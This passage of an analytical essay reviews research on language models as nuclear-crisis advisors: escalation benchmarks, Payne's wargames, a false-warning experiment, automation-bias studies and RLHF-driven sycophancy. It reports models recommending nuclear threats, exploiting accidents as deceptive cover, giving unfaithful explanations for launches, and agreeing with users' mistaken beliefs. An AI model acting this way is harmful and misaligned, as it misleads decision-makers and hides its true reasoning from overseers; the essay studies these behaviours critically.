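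The larger error was in the starting probability. Israeli intelligence had obtained an outline of the invasion plan, which it called "Jericho Wall", in 2018 and a detailed version in 2022. Most senior officers regarded the plan as a guide to building up Hamas's forces, not something Hamas was about to do. According to DW, military planners expected an invasion to cross the border at up to eight points, but Hamas had more than 60 routes.

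Only two or three junior intelligence officers insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. Shortly before the attack, one of them, a sergeant known as "V", warned senior officers by email that it was "no longer a plan only on paper", according to IDA, an American defence research institute. *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks* (Krämer, 2025) reports the military's finding that its view of Hamas had gone unchallenged for years, with no discussion of "what if we're wrong?"

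More information would probably not have fixed this. According to Lappin's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*, a panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman surveyed 25 of the military's inquiries. Israel National News reports that the panel concluded that a lack of intelligence did not cause the surprise, and that proper analysis of what the military already had could have prompted an alert.

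In the weeks before the attack, the army set up "red teams" to challenge its assumptions, but at the end of September they largely agreed with the prevailing view that Hamas did not want to escalate. Agreement among people who share sources and assumptions is weak evidence, for the same reason that agreement among similar language models is. In *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026), the historian Uri Bar-Joseph contrasts this with the surprise attack on Israel in 1973. Many people in Military Intelligence gave warnings then and its chief ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong.

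These findings come mostly from the military and the Shin Bet investigating themselves. Israel still had no state commission of inquiry in October 2026, and critics of the government warned that evidence could be lost in the meantime (Helm, 2026, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*). Hindsight also makes the signs look clearer than they were. Nobody can tell how many needless alerts a lower threshold would have caused without knowing how many earlier nights had as many signs but no attack.

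Even so, a 3% chance of a mass attack would have been enough to act on, because the precautions would have done little harm. The military's investigators concluded that it could have raised its readiness without exposing its intelligence sources. An army that recalls its officers whenever the risk reaches 3% will make about 30 unnecessary recalls for each real attack. A division guarding a border can tolerate that, but a nuclear force that went on alert as often would give its adversary reason to wonder each time whether an attack was coming.

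## How do language models behave when asked to advise in a crisis?

RYaN and the American warning computers reported dangers, and people decided how to respond. An AI strategic advisor could also recommend a response, and since 2024 researchers have tested what language models recommend in invented crises. When asked a single question about a nuclear crisis, models almost never recommend using a nuclear weapon, but they fairly often recommend threatening to use one. When playing against each other in long simulated crises, they have used nuclear weapons in nearly every game. Models often change their answer when researchers repeat a question.

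*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two early studies from 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations in a wargame. Most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and a few games ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed with the scenario.

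### A benchmark without right answers

Jensen and colleagues, who work at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, used multiple-choice questions. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, drawing on research into past crises but leaving out details that would identify those crises. Of the scenarios, 76 are about how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate a conflict. The other 75 are split equally between three questions: whether a state should cooperate on arms control, how strongly it should act against another country's nuclear programme, and whether it should build nuclear weapons itself.

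In one escalation scenario, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a state's nuclear arsenal. The model must recommend no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a threat of nuclear force, or the use of nuclear force. The researchers varied which country received the advice and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, which turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Between July and October 2026, they gave each prompt five times to each of eight models, producing 380,560 responses.

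The benchmark measures how often a model picks each option and what changes its choice. It doesn't score any answer as correct, because experts disagree about such questions. The models hardly ever declined to advise, and refused on safety or ethical grounds only six times in the whole set.

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat or use | Nuclear use alone | Same answer in all five runs | Nuclear in some runs, not in others |
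|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 10% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 20% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 8% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 13% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 23% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15% | under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 10% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3 | 45% | 16% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% |

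The first three columns of figures are shares of each model's answers to the escalation scenarios, and the last two are shares of the escalation prompts.

Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats. That is some comfort, but recommending a threat is still serious when a government's adversary may be looking for signs of an attack, as the KGB was in 1983. GLM chose nuclear options most often and ERNIE least often. Both come from Chinese companies, so the developer's country doesn't explain the gap. The percentages depend on the scenarios, and milder crises would presumably produce fewer threats.

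In escalation, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models had significantly different patterns of answers, whereas models often share the same wrong answers on exam questions. The differences did not carry over to other subjects. Claude was among the less forceful models in escalation, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. When asked whether to build nuclear weapons, each of the eight models advised against it at least 99% of the time. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against using the results to rank models for nuclear decision support.

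### The same question, five times

Models gave the same recommendation in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of the prompts, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. On 11%, the same model recommended no escalation in one run and a nuclear threat or strike in another.

DeepSeek was the least consistent, and 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts that produced a non-nuclear answer in other runs. A headquarters that asked it only once would have received a recommendation with reasons, but no sign that another run might contradict it.

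This also makes models hard to test. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five on average. A tester who asks once will miss this 80% of the time, and one who asks five times will still miss it 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The runs were not quite identical because the researchers shuffled the five options each time, but this probably explains little of the disagreement. If order had no effect, each position on the list would get 20% of the answers, and the actual shares ranged from about 17% to 23%.

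The researchers also ran the models at a temperature of 1, a setting that leaves some chance in the choice of each word. A lower setting would make the answers more repeatable but not better founded, because a slight rewording could still change the answer of a model that is almost evenly split between two options. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shrivastava and colleagues in which rewording a military crisis changed models' decisions, as did running the same wording again.

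Consistency is no proof of good advice either. Gemini was the most consistent model in escalation, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

### Which country the model is advising

The researchers put nine nuclear-armed states into otherwise identical scenarios. On average, the eight models gave nuclear answers 31% of the time when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan, 17% for Russia and France, 14% for Britain, 12% for China, 11% for India and Israel, and 10% for the United States. GLM had the widest range, from 55% for North Korea to under 10% for Israel.

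Some of these differences may be sensible, since a good advisor should take a country's nuclear policy into account. Pakistan's policy is to threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and in a sample of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The benchmark cannot distinguish this kind of knowledge from a stereotype learned in training, and Jensen and colleagues decline to call the differences bias.

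The distinction matters a great deal for estimating intentions. If staff ask a model to play the North Korean leadership and predict its next move, the same tendency could give the prediction a high starting probability of nuclear threats. The staff would see the prediction without the assumption behind it, much as Soviet leaders saw VRYAN's score without its premise.

The pattern may not hold across different types of question. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* describes an earlier benchmark in which all eight models recommended more escalation for the United States, Britain and France than for China. That test used older models and broader foreign policy questions, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, the difference makes it risky to assume that a model tested on one subject will treat countries the same way on another.

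### Added pressure and missing options

A second set of changes added two sentences to the scenario, one presenting the situation as a threat to the state's survival and the other raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. When the second sentence concerned a strategic strike, the share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. When the second sentence concerned a tactical strike, only DeepSeek's answers changed significantly, by 5.4 points.

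These effects are smaller than those of changing the country. But DeepSeek's figure still rose from about 16% to 24%, and a worried staff officer could easily write two such sentences without meaning to influence the advice. The test can't show which sentence caused the rise, because the researchers never tested the one about survival on its own.

Multiple choice also forces models into answers they might not otherwise give. To check this, the researchers reran a small sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option and asked any model that chose it to propose something else. The models chose it in 12 of 64 responses on escalation and 28 of 72 on the other subjects. Most of the 40 proposals combined listed options or attached conditions to them, for example by pairing diplomacy with a military threat held in reserve. For 28 of the 40, at least one of two reviewers matched the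 proposal to the model's usual answer. Of the other 12, eight leaned towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. Only one of the 40 included a nuclear element.

The fixed list of options probably distorts the details of the advice more than its general direction, at least on escalation. The distortion was larger on arms control, since models rejected both options in 14 of 24 responses and proposed conditional cooperation each time.

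The lists also had no option to ask for more information. In 1979 and 1980, American officers recognised false alarms because they checked the sensors before doing anything irreversible. A model could not recommend such a check in the main test.

### Three models in a simulated crisis

A real crisis involves a series of decisions, with each side reacting to the other. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

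On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do (the signal) and chose what it would actually do (the action), which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. They could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, but the program gave each one a value between −95 and 1,000. The side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

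At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and nuclear signalling, such as alerts and warnings, occurred in every game. The summary from King's College London, where Payne works, correctly calls tactical use "less common" than signalling, but the phrase makes tactical use sound rarer than it was. Full-scale nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident.

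GPT-5.2 was in both studies. It almost never recommended using a nuclear weapon in the benchmark, but it used one in every one of Payne's games with a deadline. Although the two set-ups differ in many ways, a model's restraint when it answers a single question is evidently a poor guide to its behaviour over a long confrontation.

### How deadlines reversed the results

Nine of the games had no deadline other than a distant limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the end won. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

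| Model | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

GPT-5.2 usually held back when a game had no deadline, even while losing ground, and its opponents took advantage of this. When there was a deadline, it escalated sharply as the final turn approached. Adding a deadline raised the median of its highest move in each game from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between threatening to destroy cities and a final warning before doing so).

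Time pressure may be only part of the explanation. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, which also had more alarming texts. In one, the player read that the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear strike and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, the player read that defeat would destroy the regime and that "all options must be considered". The games without deadlines concerned alliances and shifts in power. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. A fair test would be to run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

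Payne suspects that training on human ratings gave GPT-5.2 a habit of restraint that enough pressure could override, but he could not check this from outside OpenAI. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame with AI players as two nuclear-armed rivals, and they write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that they do not know what causes AI models to escalate.

### Threats and concessions

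Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the other side back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level moves where he could see what the opponent did next, and the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of them. After nuclear use or the gravest threats, the opponent de-escalated 18% of the time. Opponents more often escalated in return.

This record would be a reason for caution if a headquarters asked such a model whether a nuclear threat would work. The record is weaker evidence about human adversaries. All 268 moves come from 21 games between three models, and the moves within each game depend on one another. The scoring also rewarded the more forceful side, so an opponent that met a threat with restraint usually lost territory.

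The same rule makes Payne's most striking result harder to interpret. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The models made more than 600 decisions and never chose one, although they did reduce the level of violence under pressure. According to the texts they were given, backing down would bring disaster, and under the rules it always lost them ground. People playing to win under those rules might also have refused to concede.

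The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times. Payne counts this as the status quo, but in a real border crisis most diplomats would call it a major de-escalation.

### Forecasting the other side

The models' forecasts of their opponents' moves are the part of Payne's game closest to strategic warning. Claude's forecasts fell within 50 points of the actual move 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. This measure is lenient at the lower levels, because all the conventional actions, from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, lie between 3 and 100 points. A model that always forecast a minor border incursion, worth 50 points, would have counted as right about every one of them.

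The serious errors came when a previously restrained opponent escalated. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12. It took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve and forecast a demonstration explosion. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy cities and won. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a threat.

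Israeli intelligence made a similar mistake before 7 October 2023, when new signs looked harmless because earlier nights had been quiet. Gemini's written analysis even included the danger, so a staff officer who read it might have been better warned than one who saw only the forecast.

### Accidents that only one side knew about

Payne added accidents to imitate the confusion of war. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, including an alert or a warning, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. The program reported the accident to that model but showed its opponent only the more aggressive action.

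Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. This is unsurprising, because if each nuclear-level move has a 10% chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident in 20 such moves is 88%.

In the passages that Payne quotes, the models looked for an advantage in the accident or expressed concern about what it had revealed. They could instead have admitted it in their next public statement. Claude wrote that its accident might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing", since the opponent would take both moves as part of one plan. GPT-5.2 described its accident as a chance to appear unpredictable, and Gemini planned to use its new reputation for recklessness to hold on to territory.

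All of these passages come from the side that had the accident. They show what that side expected its opponent to believe, which is weaker evidence of how opponents actually read the move. Payne writes that neither side could tell an accident from a deliberate escalation, but under his rules the side that had the accident always knew it was one.

The design also pushed opponents towards reading accidents as hostile. Each model saw a record of the other side's recent signals and actions, and the program flagged any action that went far beyond its signal. The worst cases stayed for ten turns or more on a list headed "significant past deceptions". A large accident would presumably have appeared on that list, so if opponents treated accidents as aggression, the label may have been partly responsible.

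Even a careful reader can mistake an accident for a choice. On turn 19 of a 20-turn game, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The program then imposed an accident that raised this by three steps to an all-out attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne explains this in his analysis, but one of his footnotes says that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war. Payne had the full record of the game, while its opponent, Gemini, could see only the attack.

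It would be useful to know whether an AI advisor would raise the possibility of an accident when an adversary does something unexpectedly aggressive. Payne's game has the right structure to test this. A researcher could compare the opponent's written assessment after accidental moves with its assessment after deliberate moves of the same size, and repeat the games without the "deceptions" label.

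### A false warning

Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* describes an undergraduate thesis that put models in Petrov's position, facing a doubtful warning of a nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read about five imagined crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis came with 25 warning indicators, and the model had to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. In some runs, the model also received a risk assessment, supposedly from a military AI system. After each of the first four crises, it was told whether North Korea had launched.

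In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI system put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended striking first. Without that assessment, neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 launched a strike in any of its ten runs. When they received the assessment from a system that had been reliable in the earlier crises, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Both launched much less often if the system had made an obvious mistake earlier.

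Four good results are weak evidence that a warning system can be trusted with the decision to start a nuclear war. A system that guessed at random between "launch" and "no launch" would get all four right one time in 16. The models had the 25 indicators and could have checked the warning against them, as Petrov checked his against everything else he knew.

The models' explanations were also unreliable. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 gave no hint that the AI system had influenced it and wrote that the indicators themselves looked dangerous. Since it never launched on those indicators alone, this explanation was almost certainly wrong. An officer would have taken it for independent confirmation of the warning.

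The experiment used only one test crisis and two models that are now very old, so its rates are not evidence about current systems. It is worth repeating with newer models, and with test crises that include real attacks as well as false warnings.

One of Payne's scenarios also begins with a warning, given "with high confidence", that the opponent is in the last stages of preparing a nuclear strike. Both players seem to have received the same text. In one of these games, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike, and it de-escalated. In another, against GPT-5.2, Gemini went to all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. Claude's response shows that a model can question an alarming report, but there are too few games to tell how often models will do so. The scenario also discouraged doubt, because its text stated that failing to strike first meant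 certain destruction.

### Exercises and real preparations

None of these experiments measures whether a model can tell a military exercise from preparations for an attack, which was the central difficulty for Soviet observers in 1983. The benchmark tests what a model recommends a state do about a situation that the prompt describes as fact. In Payne's game, large exercises count as escalation, listed under "military posturing", so no player could hold a harmless one.

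A good test would give models matched sets of reports from real exercises and build-ups, without saying which is which. For example, the Russian build-up near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 ended without an invasion, while the next one led to the invasion of February 2022. But these events are covered in models' training data, so a model may recognise them and could answer correctly from memory. Researchers would have to disguise the cases thoroughly or use events from after the model's training ended. They would also have to count both false alarms and missed attacks.

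### What the objections weaken

The stakes in all these tests were invented, and nobody knows how far that changed the answers. Someone who launches missiles in a board game might not advise a president to do the same, so the 95% rate of nuclear use in Payne's games is very weak evidence of how often a model would recommend a strike to a real headquarters. The benchmark's 8% to 23% is a little more informative because its prompts are direct requests for advice and offer no reward for winning. But neither study has a human comparison. Experts might also have chosen nuclear threats in 15% of those scenarios, and their answers might have varied from person to person as much as the models' did between runs.

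The fixed options mainly affect the findings about restraint, because models often could not propose a conditional ceasefire or wait for another report. Payne's ladder includes a ceasefire proposal, but only together with an end to all military activity.

A human staff would presumably reject some of the bad advice, so a model's recommendation to use force in a test would not necessarily lead to an order. But the tests give no reason to assume that people would do this screening perfectly.

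Run-to-run disagreement is the finding least affected by these objections. It doesn't depend on which answer is right, or on how well a game imitates a war. If a model recommends restraint in one run and a nuclear threat in the next, given the same facts, at most one of those can be its best advice. Human involvement helps only if the people know to ask the model more than once. The 43% figure would change with other questions and settings, but the 2024 work on crisis simulations had already found the same problem in older models.

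The hardest objection to settle is that developers have since released newer versions of the models, which may be more consistent or less likely to make threats. The benchmark's tests took three and a half months, while the Pentagon has a 30-day target for adopting new models, so the military may already be using different models by the time such a study appears.

*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), a blogger's experiment, provides a little informal evidence about newer models. In its scenario, an enemy was about to kill 1,000 civilians, and the player could save them only with a strike that would kill 1,000 civilians on the enemy's side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese or Iranian. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, and Claude Haiku 5.5 showed it only weakly. The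 experiment tested only one kind of dilemma, but it suggests that changing the country can still change the advice, and that even models with the same name and maker need separate tests.

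## Do decision-makers trust machine advice too much, and do models echo their fears?

A language model's bad advice does harm only if somebody acts on it. People may trust a machine too much, which is called automation bias, or reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Experiments have found both, including among soldiers. But these experiments mostly test whether people change their minds when a machine's advice contradicts their own view. A leader who already fears an attack faces a different danger, that the model's advice will support that fear.

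### An aircraft-spotting test in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds in each to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

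In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either having had "extensive testing and training" or still undergoing it, and chose at random whether the recommendation was right. Participants could keep their first answer or switch, and they switched 23% of the time.

Reliance on the AI rose and then fell with a person's background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by quiz questions, exposure to the subject, and experience with AI tools or programming. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. The researchers suggest that complete beginners are wary, people who know a little overrate the machine, and people who know a lot understand its limits.

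That fits the curve, but the curve includes every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so an expert who seldom switches may be ignoring good advice. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing between "ours" and "theirs", and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to almost any adviser.

The human analyst persuaded more people than the AI did when both had been extensively tested, but the AI persuaded more when both were still in training, so participants did not simply prefer machines. They also switched more often in the harder rounds, where they could see less for themselves. Staff in a crisis headquarters would usually be in the same position.

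### Cadets and officers

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison uses the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Among trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

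The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, which would make undue distrust far more common than undue trust. But the number of trials casts doubt on these rates. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked for cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Each cadet played five easy rounds and got AI advice in about 44% of rounds, which comes to about 519 trials across all cadets. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who answered correctly, got matching advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

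The same problem would make undue trust look rarer than it was, since a cadet who had already made the AI's mistake had no right answer to abandon. The gap between cadets and the public would probably remain after correcting for this, because the public did worse at the task and so had fewer right answers to abandon. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also volunteers, and they took the test three years after the public did.

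*Black Box Warfare* (2026) offers clearer evidence of distrust. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The difference was greatest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

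Behaviour in a real war may differ. The study, as quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security, cites reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected militants in Gaza. Many operators reportedly approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting was probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders made the main decision about how far to trust the system before operators reviewed its suggestions.

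Senior American officers also attach conditions to their trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and converted their answers to a scale from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.68 for AI under partial human control and 0.59 for fully autonomous AI. It fell to 0.47 when the AI's use caused the most civilian deaths. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

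These ratings measure the officers' attitudes toward an AI technology in an imagined war. The officers did not have to accept or reject its advice. The effect of distrust also depends on what the system does. An officer who distrusts a targeting system will probably approve fewer strikes, but one who distrusts a warning system may miss a real attack.

### Do explanations, confidence labels or a sign-off help?

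In the Israeli experiments, giving people more detail about a recommendation removed the gap between the AI and the human officers. According to the abstract, explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation. But a greater willingness to approve the AI's strikes is an improvement only if those strikes were justified. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs get people to question a machine's output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

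Participants in the aircraft tests saw no percentage for the adviser's confidence, but the description of its testing played a similar role. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in training (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public sample made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust. It would be in ordinary use, where a tested system is usually more reliable. But in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so wrong advice from the "tested" adviser presumably gained credibility too.

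Participants in the aircraft tests always made the final decision, but they still accepted some wrong advice. The AI never decided alone in these tests, so it is unknown how many errors the human sign-off prevented. Lushenko's officers trusted AI more when a human kept some control. A sign-off may therefore make people more comfortable with a system whether or not the person signing catches its mistakes. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that how people rely on these systems is a greater danger than the technology alone.

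Horowitz (2026) expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. That may happen, but experience can also make the bias more likely. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The Patriot crews of 2003 had similarly learned to trust their software. If an AI advisor is right for months about supplies and troop movements, decision-makers could come to trust it too much on an adversary's intentions.

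### How human approval can teach a model to agree

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with the views its user has expressed. It can come from training models on human approval. People choose which of two answers to the same question they prefer, and a second model, called a reward model, learns from those choices to score answers. Developers then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers without moving too far from its original behaviour.

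Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In an idealised version of the training,

*chance of an answer after training ∝ chance before training × e^(β × score)*

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose, for illustration, that a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief 20% of the time. Raters who compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one prefer the agreeing one 55% of the time. A standard reward model would then score agreement higher by ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2. With β at 1, agreement rises only to 23%. It reaches 41% when β is 5 and 65% when β is 10, although the raters' preference is no stronger than before. If they slightly preferred corrections, the same training would reduce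 agreement.

Training can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on what raters reward when a user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, publicly available reward models scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, generating more answers increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others.

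Human preferences look less biased toward agreement than this might suggest. In a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human choices. In Anthropic's collection, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. In another, which sampled people across five countries, the figures were almost equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

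The two findings are compatible because a small average preference can hide a large one on certain subjects, and strong training can amplify it. For example, when users made unsound moral or personal claims, the more agreeable answer had a 23-percentage-point advantage in votes collected from an open website. It had a slight disadvantage in the five-country collection, so a developer's choice of raters matters a good deal.

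Developers also use AI models as judges, and the instructions they give these judges can accidentally reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write marking guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user was factually wrong. A small model trained on guides that emphasised 20 such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for versions trained on guides that downplayed them. The researchers had picked values likely to show the effect. When they chose 20 values at random, emphasising them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

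The public has also encountered this problem. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

### How much do recent models agree?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement when the models should have corrected or questioned the user. The newest models included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. An AI grader judged the replies, and it matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of the 299 examples checked.

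One model agreed inappropriately with fewer than 1 in 500 messages, and another with nearly half. The average rate of inappropriate agreement was 34% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it. Leaders who make clear they don't want objections may therefore get fewer from a model, as they would from their staff.

Placing a description of the user just before the message also raised the rate of inappropriate agreement, by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of someone else made little difference. Long personal conversations raised the rate by about 2 points, while equally long conversations about mathematics and programming lowered it slightly. An advisor that remembers a leader's earlier questions and known views would have both kinds of personal information.

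The users in this study were synthetic, and their messages did not ask for military assessments, so the percentages don't apply to a military headquarters. The researchers could mark a reply as sycophantic because they had already judged whether each user's claim deserved agreement. Nobody can make that judgment about a leader's belief that an adversary intends to attack, which may be correct.

This also makes sycophancy harder to train away. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.2 would exactly cancel the raters' bias and keep agreement at 20%. But the trainer must know which beliefs are false. Penalizing all agreement could produce a model that contradicts its user even when the user is right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing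 sycophancy can also leave a model less able to change its answer when it should.

### Is the exercise cover for an attack?

Suppose a leader has been worried for weeks about a neighbour's autumn military exercise and asks an AI advisor, "Is this exercise cover for an attack?" The advisor lists signs that point to an attack. Alarmed, the staff order more searches for such signs and enter the results into the system, and the leader asks again. The table shows which of these steps researchers have observed and which are still inference.

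| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model leans towards the view the leader has expressed | Observed, but on other subjects | Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests with synthetic users |
| It picks out signs that support an attack and leaves out those against | Inferred | Follows from the first step if the model treats intelligence reports in the same way |
| The staff accept the list without checking it | Inferred | The aircraft and targeting experiments point in different directions |
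| The staff order more searches for the same signs | Observed in history, not in studies of AI advice | KGB headquarters did this in RYaN |
| The new reports make the model agree more strongly | Inferred | Personal conversations raise agreement, but the tests did not include intelligence reports |
| The leader becomes more afraid | Inferred | Even for RYaN, the evidence about the top Soviet leaders is thin |

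No study listed here has observed the whole loop. The loop's danger would depend on how the leader interpreted the model's answers. Suppose the leader starts with a 5% chance of an attack and believes the model works like a neutral analyst, who would report worrying signs 90% of the time before an attack and 30% of the time before an ordinary exercise. Each alarming answer then triples the odds. After three such answers, if the leader treats them as independent, the estimate rises to 59%.

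Now suppose the model echoes the leader's fear and would report worrying signs before 80% of ordinary exercises. Each answer should then multiply the odds by only 1.125, and three of them justify an estimate of 7%. The leader can't tell from the answers alone whether the model is echoing that fear.

Distrust of machines would give less protection here than the experiments suggest. An Israeli officer who doubted the AI's recommendation could refuse the strike, and a cadet could keep their first answer. In the loop, the advice matches what the leader already thinks, so the leader doesn't have to choose between the machine and their own judgement. Even a leader who gives the model no weight may still order the extra searches. An experiment on this would first have to make participants fear something, then measure whether they check a model's advice less carefully when it matches that fear.

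### A model that argues the other side

The same technology could work against the loop. A headquarters can instruct a model to argue against the prevailing view, which a junior officer might avoid doing for fear of harming their career. In a study built around a crisis over Taiwan, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) thought AI might reduce groupthink or make it worse.

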